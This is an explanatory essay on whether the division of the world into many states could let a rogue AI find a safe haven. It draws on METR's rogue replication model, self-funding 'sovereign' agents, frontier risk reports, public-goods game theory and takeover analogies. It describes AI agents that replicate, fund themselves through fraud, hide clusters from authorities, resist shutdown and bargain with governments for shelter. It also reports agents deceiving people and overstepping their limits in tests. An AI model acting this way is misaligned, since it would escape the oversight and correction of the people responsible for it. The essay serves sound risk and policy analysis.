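# Jurisdictional Fragmentation and Safe Havens for Rogue AI

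## What would a rogue AI need from a safe haven?

Jurisdictional fragmentation is the division of legal authority among nearly two hundred states, each of which makes law for its own territory and, with few exceptions, enforces it only there. Smugglers, tax avoiders and pirates have long exploited this division. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence now ask whether a rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer, its operator and any government, could do the same. Such a system might find a safe haven, a place or legal arrangement that puts it beyond the effective reach of those who want to stop it. The division may also work in humanity's favour, because no single government's capture would decide the outcome for everyone.

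### What it takes to keep running

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (chips, and the power and buildings they need) can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights and cannot recall the copies. A rogue AI built on an open-weight model can download another copy of itself, while one built on a closed model first has to get its weights off the developer's machines or find a human who will steal them.

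A rogue AI's model file can't run without suitable hardware, and the most capable models need several specialised processors working together, with the cooling and electricity to match. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a piece on AI policy, calls this need for hardware the one intrinsic limit on how far such systems can copy themselves. Unlike most software, which costs almost nothing per extra copy, a large language model needs substantial computation for every answer, and somebody has to pay for it.

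A rogue AI also needs money, which it must earn, steal or receive from a sympathiser. It needs people and firms that will deal with it, knowingly or not: a company that rents out servers, a utility that supplies power, a technician who replaces a failed chip, a service that accepts its payments. Stolen computing time can replace some of these until the owner notices. Each of these needs has a physical location or involves a person or firm with an address, so the police could in principle intervene. Whether they do depends on the local law and government.

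### Why enforcement stops at the border

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of courts to decide cases, and enforcement jurisdiction is the right to arrest people, seize property or switch off machines. A state's rules and court cases can fairly easily cover conduct abroad. Many states punish crimes that their citizens commit abroad, or foreign acts that do damage at home. But a state may normally enforce its rules only inside its own territory.

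The classic statement comes from the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule or treaty permits it. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after his ship reached Constantinople. The court let the prosecution stand even though the collision happened outside Turkey. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore there, but its police could not have followed him into France if he had sailed straight home.

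If a rogue AI is attacking a state's hospitals, the state can outlaw the system and its courts can order the servers shut down, but if the servers are abroad, it has to ask the host state to do it. Treaties on extradition and mutual legal assistance (formal requests for another country's police or prosecutors to act) exist for this purpose, but the host can be slow or refuse. Governments still disagree about whether disabling a foreign server over the network, without anyone crossing a border, breaks the rule against enforcing one state's laws on another's territory without consent.

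Two further rules protect the host. The principle of non-intervention bars a state from coercing another on matters the other may decide freely, such as economic policy. The International Court of Justice applied this principle against the United States in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986. The United Nations Charter separately prohibits the use of force, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. A government that tolerates an unusual computing business can therefore invoke much the same law that protects its elections. Other states keep full authority within their own territory, though, so they can forbid their own firms to sell the host chips or carry its payments. Because a rogue AI needs many things, these states have many supplies and services they could restrict.

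### Four kinds of haven

A haven exists wherever nobody with the right to enforce does so, and the reasons for that differ enough to need separate names.

The host state may not know that a rogue AI is there. The AI could rent servers, or run its own in an ordinary warehouse, in a country where the police are competent but have no reason to look for it. This kind of haven can exist even in a rich, well-governed country, and it lasts until somebody detects the machines.

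The host state may know that a rogue AI is running on its territory but be unable to act, because it lacks trained officers or has lost control of the area where the computers are. Such a government will often agree to foreign help. Its weakness also limits what a rogue AI could gain there, since a poor or disordered state tends to have less computing power.

The host state may know about the system and be able to act against it, but choose not to. It may profit from the system, hope to use it against rivals, or disbelieve other governments' warnings about the danger. Private actors may also have gained control over the government's decisions, which is known as state capture. In these cases territorial sovereignty protects the system most, because the host will not act even after the system is detected and will not invite other states to do so.

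Finally, a safe haven may lie outside any country's territory, on the high seas or in orbit, although ships and satellites remain under the jurisdiction of the state that registers them.

A single system could have several of these at once, with copies in a dozen countries whose governments are unaware of them and one in a country whose government refuses to act. The two kinds of haven need largely different remedies. Better monitoring closes the first kind but does nothing about the second.

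### The replication scenario

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out the scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. The paper describes a series of steps that must all succeed for the scenario to happen.

The scenario starts when weights leave the developer's control because someone steals them, someone publishes them or the AI copies itself out. Some copies then run as agents that no one controls, using software that lets them browse, write programs and use online services over many steps. A person may have released them deliberately or lost control of them. The agents make money, perhaps through online fraud, and spend it on compute to run more copies, which make more money. METR's analysts saw no decisive barrier to growth on a large scale. At some point the authorities notice and try to shut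 the agents down, but by then the agents have spread over many hidden clusters of chips, none of them essential to the rest. METR thought the authorities would struggle. Large-scale harm follows only if the surviving agents can do serious damage as well as keep themselves running.

METR nevertheless decided to give the threat a lower priority. Agents can be hard to eradicate without being very dangerous. A population of roughly human-level agents that supports itself through petty fraud might be as hard to eliminate as petty fraud itself and do about as much damage. It would need considerably greater abilities or far more resources to threaten a state. Governments aware of the problem would presumably guard the supply of new chips more closely, leaving the agents with ageing hardware. Criminals and hostile states, meanwhile, could use equally capable AI under their own control.

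In this scenario, the haven is almost always a host that doesn't know it is harboring the AI. The hidden clusters METR describes have to go unnoticed but don't need a friendly government, so the number of states matters less to METR's argument than one might expect. Borders would slow the search once it had begun, but they would matter far more if a government learned of the clusters on its territory and chose to leave them running.

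### Agents that pay their own way

METR's scenario left open how an agent would finance itself in practice. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, takes up that problem. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that works without real-time human oversight, acquires and spends enough resources to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor, can move or copy itself between infrastructures so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and adapts its behaviour when conditions change. Such an agent need not be malicious. The paper analyses agents that keep pursuing whatever goal their developer gave them, such as steady revenue, after the developer has lost interest or disappeared. They would still count as rogue AI under the definition given above, since nobody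 controls them any longer.

Two conditions carry most of the argument. The first is an ordinary break-even test over some period, say a week:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Expected revenue has to cover the cost of running the model, of outside tools, of rented servers, of payment fees and of failed attempts. Inference is the technical word for running a trained model. The second condition concerns survival:

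λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

A rogue AI needs to produce new working copies faster than anyone removes old ones. The removal rate depends on jurisdiction, and is high where police act quickly and low where a request has to pass through two foreign ministries. If even one place removes copies more slowly than they reproduce there, the AI survives in that place after all other countries have eliminated it, provided it can still find chips and customers.

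Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to this condition. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, and revoking a password stops the agent. A Level 2 agent funds itself but runs on one host, so shutting down that host stops it, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent treats each host as disposable and continues through its copies. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own tools and strategies when platforms change their rules. A Level 2 agent has the most to gain from a protector, since it depends on one provider's willingness to keep serving it. From Level 3 upwards, a large number of indifferent providers would serve the agent nearly as well as a protector.

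Published figures give only thin evidence that an AI agent could earn enough to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's account, posted on a social network, of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a report by the AI company MiniMax that its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would clear about $32 a week before tools, fees and failures, but the two figures describe different systems. Benchmarks do suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on a range of tasks, although, as the researchers concede, most benchmarks set one isolated task at a time, and a self-funding agent would have to find customers, deliver work and get paid continuously.

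A rogue AI would also have to get past online platforms, which ban accounts that look automated and ask for proof of identity. Cryptocurrency would let it hold money without a bank's approval, since whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the wallet. It would still have to find a seller of computing power who accepts the coins, though a few already do. The wallet would attract thieves, who can plant instructions in the text the AI reads to trick it into sending them the money.

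Qu and colleagues therefore conclude that regulation tied to a location or legal entity may be less effective against such agents. They would prefer that governments shape the environment these agents operate in, for instance by watching for unusual patterns of automated computing purchases. They consider the objection that cloud companies and governments could simply prevent these agents, and reply that central control would make them rarer but not impossible. That is probably right, but it is a weak claim, since the same is true of nearly every crime. How much anyone should worry depends on how many such agents there are and what resources they control.

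In November 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, brought the idea into security policy. A report by its researcher Ben Hayum, described in Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, separates persistent agents from sovereign agents. Persistent agents are the kind that overstepped their limits during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and attacked real organisations. Sovereign agents would acquire computing resources, replicate across networks and resist attempts to stop them, in order to keep existing. (Qu and colleagues use "persistence" to mean the ability to outlive a shutdown, which Hayum's persistent agents lack.) Hayum sees three ways in which an agent could become sovereign: someone might instruct it to survive, someone might give it a task so long or so hard that it never ends, or the agent might work out that staying in existence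 is the best means to its goal.

He warns that if such agents built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to stop them. His eight recommendations include secure environments for testing sovereign agents, new laws to strengthen control points such as identity checks and payment systems, and liability for people who release such agents. He also wants the United States to lead an international effort to restrict the release of open-weight models.

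The Hyperdimensional essayist disagrees sharply on that last point. He considers self-sovereign AI inevitable, reports having met well-resourced people who intend to release swarms of such agents, and doubts that a ban on open weights or any other regulation would prevent it. He thinks more open-weight models might even help people defend themselves. He would give agents persistent identifiers, blacklist the criminal ones and freeze their assets, and let the law-abiding ones work, since he thinks a total ban on agents would push all of them into crime. A ban on open weights that some countries don't adopt is weak, because weights published in one country are available everywhere. His own scheme has a similar weakness, because a blacklist binds only the firms that consult it.

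### What current systems have shown

The best outside evidence on agents inside the leading AI companies comes from a pilot exercise that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term comes from a forum post, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which suggested sorting possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve one.

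METR concluded that the agents it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one alive against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an AI would need to hide from police in several countries. As for motive, agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

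The exercise was limited because companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information, and could have private details removed. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions and expects rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively plans another round for late 2026.

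METR's finding that rogue agents would lose to a company hunting them on its own servers may also not carry over to safe havens. The company owns every machine, can read every log and needs nobody's permission to cut the power, so it is in the position of a state acting entirely within its own territory. The finding is weak evidence about what would happen if the machines were in nine countries.

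Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built RepliBench to test models on the component tasks of autonomous replication in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers. A model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that can may still fail to combine them. UK AISI's later survey of trends reported a steep rise in the underlying skills, with the best models completing hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the same survey found fast increases in self-replication capabilities. However, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a January summary by the law firm CMS, notes that the institute had no evidence of models trying to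 replicate spontaneously. These findings predate the models of summer 2026.

Some AI agents partially escaped that summer. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Hyperdimensional, their weights never left OpenAI's machines and they didn't look for replacement compute, so someone could always have unplugged the hardware. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that when agents in one of the British institute's own tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting the problem. American agencies now call such events "control incidents". Their voluntary guidance of 16 October 2026, summarised in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, defines them as significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits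 on its task or on human oversight when neither an operator nor an adversary directed them.

An agent can cause a control incident in minutes through a single misconfiguration, but to sustain itself it must keep a copy of its weights somewhere its former owner cannot reach, pay for chips every day, and replace what the authorities take away. The developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, said they had created an AI that could secure its own resources, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. According to Digi24, Hayum said that agents' abilities were still limited at the time but have advanced considerably since. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* mentions experiments at Anthropic in which agents set up inference on different hardware and replicated across a network, but it does not identify the study or its conditions.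 Even if this account is accurate, it describes copying inside an experiment. No one has publicly demonstrated the harder part, which is paying for chips for months while someone with legal authority tries to take them away.

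## Does division into many states weaken humanity or protect it?

A rogue AI may need only one tolerant country to keep running. An AI trying to defeat humanity, however, may have to overcome every country, because people need only one to hold out. Economists developed terms for both situations decades ago to describe problems of disease and pollution.

### Weakest links, best shots and sums

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, so each person or country is tempted to leave providing it to others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. In a sum-of-efforts task, such as cutting greenhouse gases, the outcome depends on the total, because a tonne cut in any country has the same effect. In a weakest-link task, the outcome equals the smallest contribution,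 just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In a best-shot task, it equals the largest, so one laboratory that works out how to make a vaccine supplies that knowledge to the world.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these categories to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His clearest example of a weakest-link problem is eradicating a disease, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. He puts defence against bioterrorism in the same class, and notes that a government that cannot rely on others to prevent an attack will probably spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

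Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, turned the idea into a model of computer security that fits states quite well. Participant i gains v(i) if the system holds and pays c(i) for each unit of effort x(i), so its expected payoff is

P(F) × v(i) − c(i) × x(i)

where P is the probability that the system holds and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. When F is the minimum, effort above the lowest level achieves nothing, so everyone comes down to the level of the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs. Each newcomer might be worse than the worst so far, and the system becomes less reliable as it grows. When F is the sum, the keenest participant does the work while the others coast, so newcomers can only help. But if all the participants are identical, adding more of them changes nothing in either case. By this reasoning, 193 governments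 (the membership of the United Nations) with the same competence and the same interest in stopping a rogue AI would be about as safe as one. The danger comes from how much governments differ.

Hirshleifer showed that people shirk less in weakest-link tasks because each participant knows that their own failure would make the whole effort fail, and he thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link tasks and the most in best-shot ones. The result assumes that every participant wants the effort to succeed, which isn't true of a government that expects to profit from sheltering a rogue AI.

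Governments can fail even when they all share a goal. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concluded that the world might easily have failed to eradicate smallpox. Some countries couldn't eliminate the disease unless others paid. According to figures in his earlier chapter, the campaign cost about $100 million in outside help and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet voluntary contributions remained small.

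Barrett also lists what makes a disease eradicable, and a rogue AI would fit the list badly. One condition is that the disease has no animal host. Health officials gave up trying to eradicate yellow fever after scientists found that monkeys carried it. A copy of an AI's weights on a disk is like an animal host, because the AI can spread from it again years after the last running copy has gone. Eradication also requires reliable diagnosis, and a hidden server shows no outward signs. Once the weights have spread, governments therefore probably can't get rid of every copy, and the realistic aim is to keep the running copies few and short of resources.

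### Which kind of task is stopping a rogue AI?

Keeping a model's weights from getting out depends on the least secure of those who hold them. For the most capable closed models, the holders are a few companies in a few countries, so few actors have to succeed. An open-weight release in any country removes this stage of protection altogether.

Once copies are loose, depriving them of chips looks more like a task in which each country's efforts add up. If the AI's strength depends on its total compute, a country that shuts down the clusters on its territory helps even if its neighbour does nothing, unless the AI can rent the same capacity next door. Barrett describes a similar effect with pollution, where industry shifts to countries that haven't tightened their rules. The easier it is for the AI to move, the closer the task comes to a weakest-link problem, in which the least strict country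 determines the outcome.

Finding the AI is mostly a best-shot task, because one intelligence service, or one cloud company that recognises an odd pattern of purchases, can warn everybody. Many independent searchers therefore help, although each may leave the work to the others. They help less when a country conceals evidence inside its borders. Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret at first, and Barrett notes that they had no legal duty to report it, since international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

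Fighting the AI can belong to any of the three categories. If one state has the means to destroy the haven, the outcome depends on that state's best shot. A long contest depends on combined resources. Varian's model also includes an attacker, and success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less burdensome for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up; otherwise it has to make its maximum effort indefinitely. If the aim is only for some free human society to survive, one successful defender is enough.

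### The arithmetic of one haven and one holdout

The chance that at least one of n independent states becomes a haven, if each has probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 193 states independently had a 1% chance of giving a rogue AI safe haven, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 18%. Keeping it below 5% would require each government's chance to be below about one in 3,800, and few human institutions are that reliable.

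Under the same formula, division is better when one holdout is enough. If ten independent centres each have a 20% chance of holding out against a hostile AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. A single world authority would need an 89% chance to match them. The advantage shrinks quickly if one survivor cannot recover alone. If at least three centres must hold out, the chance of success falls to about 32%.

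Both results assume that the states' fates are independent. Suppose instead that states fall into groups whose members always go the same way.

| Chance of at least one | All independent | In groups | All alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haven among 193 states, 1% each | 86% | 10% (ten groups) | 1% |
| Holdout among ten centres, 20% each | 89% | 36% (two groups) | 20% |

Correlation between states makes it less likely that any haven exists, which is good, and less likely that any holdout exists, which is bad. The average number of havens stays at about two, however. With perfect correlation, there would be no havens 99 times out of 100 and 193 havens the other time.

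Whether some centres of power could hold out against a rogue AI depends on whether they are as separate as they look. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers within hours, in hospitals, airports and banks in many countries. The countries' separate laws made no difference because the computers ran the same software. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run up to three of their smartest AIs in a million copies, there are basically ten minds making almost every decision. Ten governments advised by copies of one model might therefore amount to a single centre of power.

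A haven also has to be large enough to matter. Suppose twenty states have enough chips and power to host a dangerous system, and each has only a 0.1% chance of becoming a haven because it is well governed and closely watched. If each of the other 173 states has a 1.1% chance, the average is still about 1% and the chance of a haven somewhere is still about 86%, but the chance of a haven in one of the twenty is only about 2%. These numbers are invented, and a rogue AI might hide in a rich country without its government's knowledge. Still, the example shows that the 86% could come almost entirely from states too poor to be useful to a rogue AI. The amount of compute that potential havens could host therefore matters more than the number of them.

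### How division could help a rogue AI

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky disputes the common view that companies and governments with AI will keep one another in check. He argues that this works when people control their AIs, but if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and cooperate across borders, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs relative to that of humans. Borders would then hinder police trying to stop the AIs but not the AIs themselves.

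Karnofsky doesn't assume that the AIs are cleverer than people. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Most of their servers would be in a few places that humans could attack, so the AIs would want what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories in safety. Human accomplices might rent it for them, or a government might agree to protect it. Outsiders would hesitate to attack a headquarters that became dangerous enough, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today, and the AIs' intentions might stay unclear until it was too late.

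However, a haven can run only as many AI copies as its chips allow. With a thousandth of the computing power in Karnofsky's example, it would have about 300,000 workers, enough for a formidable company but hardly a rival civilisation. It would have to grow quickly while the rest of the world ran far more AIs, which could oppose it unless they had changed sides too. Karnofsky stipulates that AIs everywhere would cooperate against people and says he is leaving the reasons for another occasion, so his argument depends on an assumption he does not defend there.

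Karnofsky's headquarters might need a government's help, and rivalry between governments could make that help cheaper. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the AI researcher Carl Shulman, covers several routes to an AI takeover, and one is to offer technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. Suppose a government values the AI's offer at g, expects to suffer harm h if the AI finds a haven anywhere, and thinks that some other state will accept with probability r if it refuses. Refusing prevents the harm only when nobody else accepts, so a purely self-interested government takes the deal if

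g > (1 − r) × h

If each of 192 other states has an independent 1% chance of accepting the AI's offer, the chance that at least one accepts, r, is about 85%. The AI then needs to offer a government only about 15% of the harm it will cause that government. Under a single world authority, r would be zero and the offer would have to exceed the whole harm. A government that expects others to reason this way will also raise its estimate of r, and so accept a smaller offer.

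But other states can change these numbers. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, compensated developing countries for the cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments facing a rogue AI could likewise offer its host more than the AI does, or punish the host. The AI would also have to persuade its host that it would keep its promises, and an AI already acting outside anyone's control has no obvious way to do that.

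Kokotajlo, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, concludes from three historical cases that a small force with a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer much larger powers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and subjugated their allies. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with the help of local allies, against opponents who sometimes had more cannon. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might win by advising one human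 faction against another and end up as its de facto ruler.

Smallpox and other infections killed a huge share of the population of the Americas, and one commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that they explain the conquests far better than strategy does. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Disease can't explain Albuquerque's success, but he was less successful than the essay implies, since his attack on Aden in 1513 failed. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

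The same conquests also provide evidence that division can protect people. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, which was possible because so many people obeyed one man. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to seize, and they kept much of their land out of Spanish hands until Spanish rule ended. Internal divisions gave the invaders allies, but centralised government helped them too, so the conquests don't show that a united world would be safer.

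A state might also shelter a rogue AI through an honest mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the underlying problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each judges its merits separately, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Suppose that hosting a certain system would be harmful, and that each government, deciding independently, has a 2.3% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be safe. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 21% with ten governments and 99% with 193.

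Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that when each member of a group can act alone, members give weight to what the others think before doing so, for example by following a majority. The same reasoning applies to governments that might bomb a harmless data centre, wrongly believing it houses a rogue AI. A single authority would make this mistake much less often, but if it did, no other government would have the power to refuse to go along with it.

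### How division could protect people

The economist Bryan Caplan opposed world government partly because a totalitarian one might last indefinitely. He argued that totalitarian regimes have weakened partly because their subjects and leaders could compare life at home with life in freer and richer countries, and a world regime would have no neighbours to be compared with. He was writing about human rulers, but an AI that gained control of a world government, by persuasion, blackmail or becoming indispensable to it, would have the same advantage. In a divided world it would have to capture government after government, and the later ones would have seen what happened to the first. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, objects to world government on the grounds that peoples want different things, no ideal method exists for combining their preferences,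 and a world government would inevitably favour some over others.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom offers a positive argument for division. She studied farmers and fishers who managed shared water and fishing grounds without a central authority, and favoured polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision overlap and learn from one another's mistakes. She later argued that action on climate change could grow from many levels at once without waiting for a global treaty. For AI, one country might try strict licensing, another might require insurance, and others might copy whatever works. The analogy is weaker for safe havens. The fishers in Ostrom's cases had to live with the damage they did to their own waters, and they could watch and punish one another. A government that shelters a rogue AI might expect most of the damage to fall on other countries.

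Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better cybersecurity and protection against epidemics. He prefers ones that work without a central controller. If this succeeded, havens would matter less, because anything that came out of them would do less harm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that it would succeed, because some weapons, above all biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against. Independent armies and power grids are of little use against a pathogen that crosses every border. However, Sienicki and Sienicki observe that human populations are scattered and live in very different conditions, so an argument that AI will cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival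 would fail everywhere.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting advanced AI development, compared four possible futures. They rated the risk of losing control of AI as high under light regulation like today's, and also as high if the United States races to establish unilateral control over AI everywhere. By their ratings, putting one government in charge does not in itself reduce the danger. They rated the risk as low only under an internationally coordinated halt, which they still judged to carry a moderate risk of locking in a bad political order. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers with a declared preference. The future they prefer depends on states cooperating without merging into one.

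### What the dispute turns on

The two sides often assume different kinds of AI. People who fear division assume that a small haven can grow into a large threat before the rest of the world reacts, while people who welcome it assume that defenders have time to learn from the first country to fall. If an AI could multiply its strength a thousandfold in a few months from a few warehouses, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the country with the weakest defenses, and the 86% figure would be the relevant one. If growth takes years of buying chips and building power stations, the outcome depends on combined resources, and an isolated haven falls behind.

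The loyalty of the other AIs matters as much. If most of them keep working for the people who operate them, a haven faces the overwhelming majority of the world's computing power. If they collude, the centres are not independent, and the 89% chance of a holdout falls towards 20%. Nobody has good evidence about how future systems would behave in such a conflict, which may depend on whether countries rely on models from the same few developers.

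Few advocates on either side distinguish divided legal authority from diverse equipment. Divided authority helps a rogue AI when police cannot follow it over a border, while diverse equipment hinders it by making it break into ten different systems instead of one. Governments could reduce the legal obstacles by sharing intelligence about hidden clusters and agreeing to cut off those clusters' chips, while keeping their own armies, grids and software separate. Kokotajlo now favours a similar mixture. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines a plan in which several companies in several countries would reach comparable levels of AI, and each country would regulate its own industry, with no single global regulator. New data centres would be built where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

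## How much AI computing could a weakly governed state host?

Countries with weak governments tend to have little AI hardware and poor electricity supplies, but a rogue AI might not need much of either to be dangerous. A useful test case is a site drawing 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the average consumption of 8,000 American homes, which would be small for an AI data centre but large for the power systems of some fragile states.

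### What a data centre needs

An AI data centre needs specialised chips, steady electricity, cooling, a data connection, spare parts and technicians. Nearly every country has to import the chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A fragile state has difficulty finding a seller, although smugglers have taken far more chips into China than a 10 MW data centre would hold.

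Electricity supply varies greatly between countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald that many places in Africa lack reliable power. Microsoft chooses sites largely by market need, electricity and skilled labour. The table gives approximate figures for five countries, mostly from the past ten years.

| Country | Supply | Interruptions | 10 MW as a share of supply |
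|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 33 MW from the capital's main plant when it opened in 2019 | Fewer than one person in ten has electricity | 30% |
| Somalia | About 100 MW, mostly from private diesel generators | No national grid | 10% |
| Afghanistan | About 600 MW of its own, plus larger imports | Attacks on import lines have blacked out Kabul | Under 2% |
| Libya | About 5,500 MW usable, against a summer peak above 7,000 MW | Cuts of over 12 hours a day in the worst recent summers | 0.2% |
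| Nigeria | 4,000–5,000 MW delivered, from about 13,000 MW installed | About a dozen grid collapses in 2024 | 0.2% |

In South Sudan or Somalia, the site would take so much of the electricity supply that it would be hard to hide. In Libya or Nigeria, its demand would hardly be noticeable, but the power would keep failing. Nigerian firms told World Bank surveyors in 2014 that they had about 33 outages in a typical month.

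The operator could avoid the grid by running generators. At a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 10 MW site would burn 60,000 litres a day, or about two road tankers. At a dollar a litre, that is about $22 million a year. Most businesses could not afford this, but AI chips cost far more than their fuel. Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, put the hardware for one planned Oracle cluster at about $50,000 per chip, so 5,000 such chips would cost $250 million. Generators in Libya or Nigeria could also burn the gas that oil companies flare at their wells. A bad grid therefore makes a haven more expensive and easier to spot, but does not rule it out.

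The data connection is a smaller obstacle. A 500-gigabyte model file takes about 11 hours to download over a 100-megabit line, and agents that mostly exchange text could manage with a satellite dish. Maintenance is harder. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 chips in 2024. At the same rate, 6,000 chips would have about three interruptions a day. Software can recover from many of these, but somebody has to replace a dead chip, and the spare has to come from abroad. Even governments that want their own AI industry struggle to find people with these skills. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a June workshop, found that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

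### Where the chips are now

Most of the world's AI compute is in two countries with powerful governments. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The American share of new supply seems to be growing, and reached about 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. In a separate Epoch count of large clusters in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of total performance and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

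Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many owners rent out their machines over the internet. A rogue AI could therefore rent chips in Virginia without owning a server anywhere.

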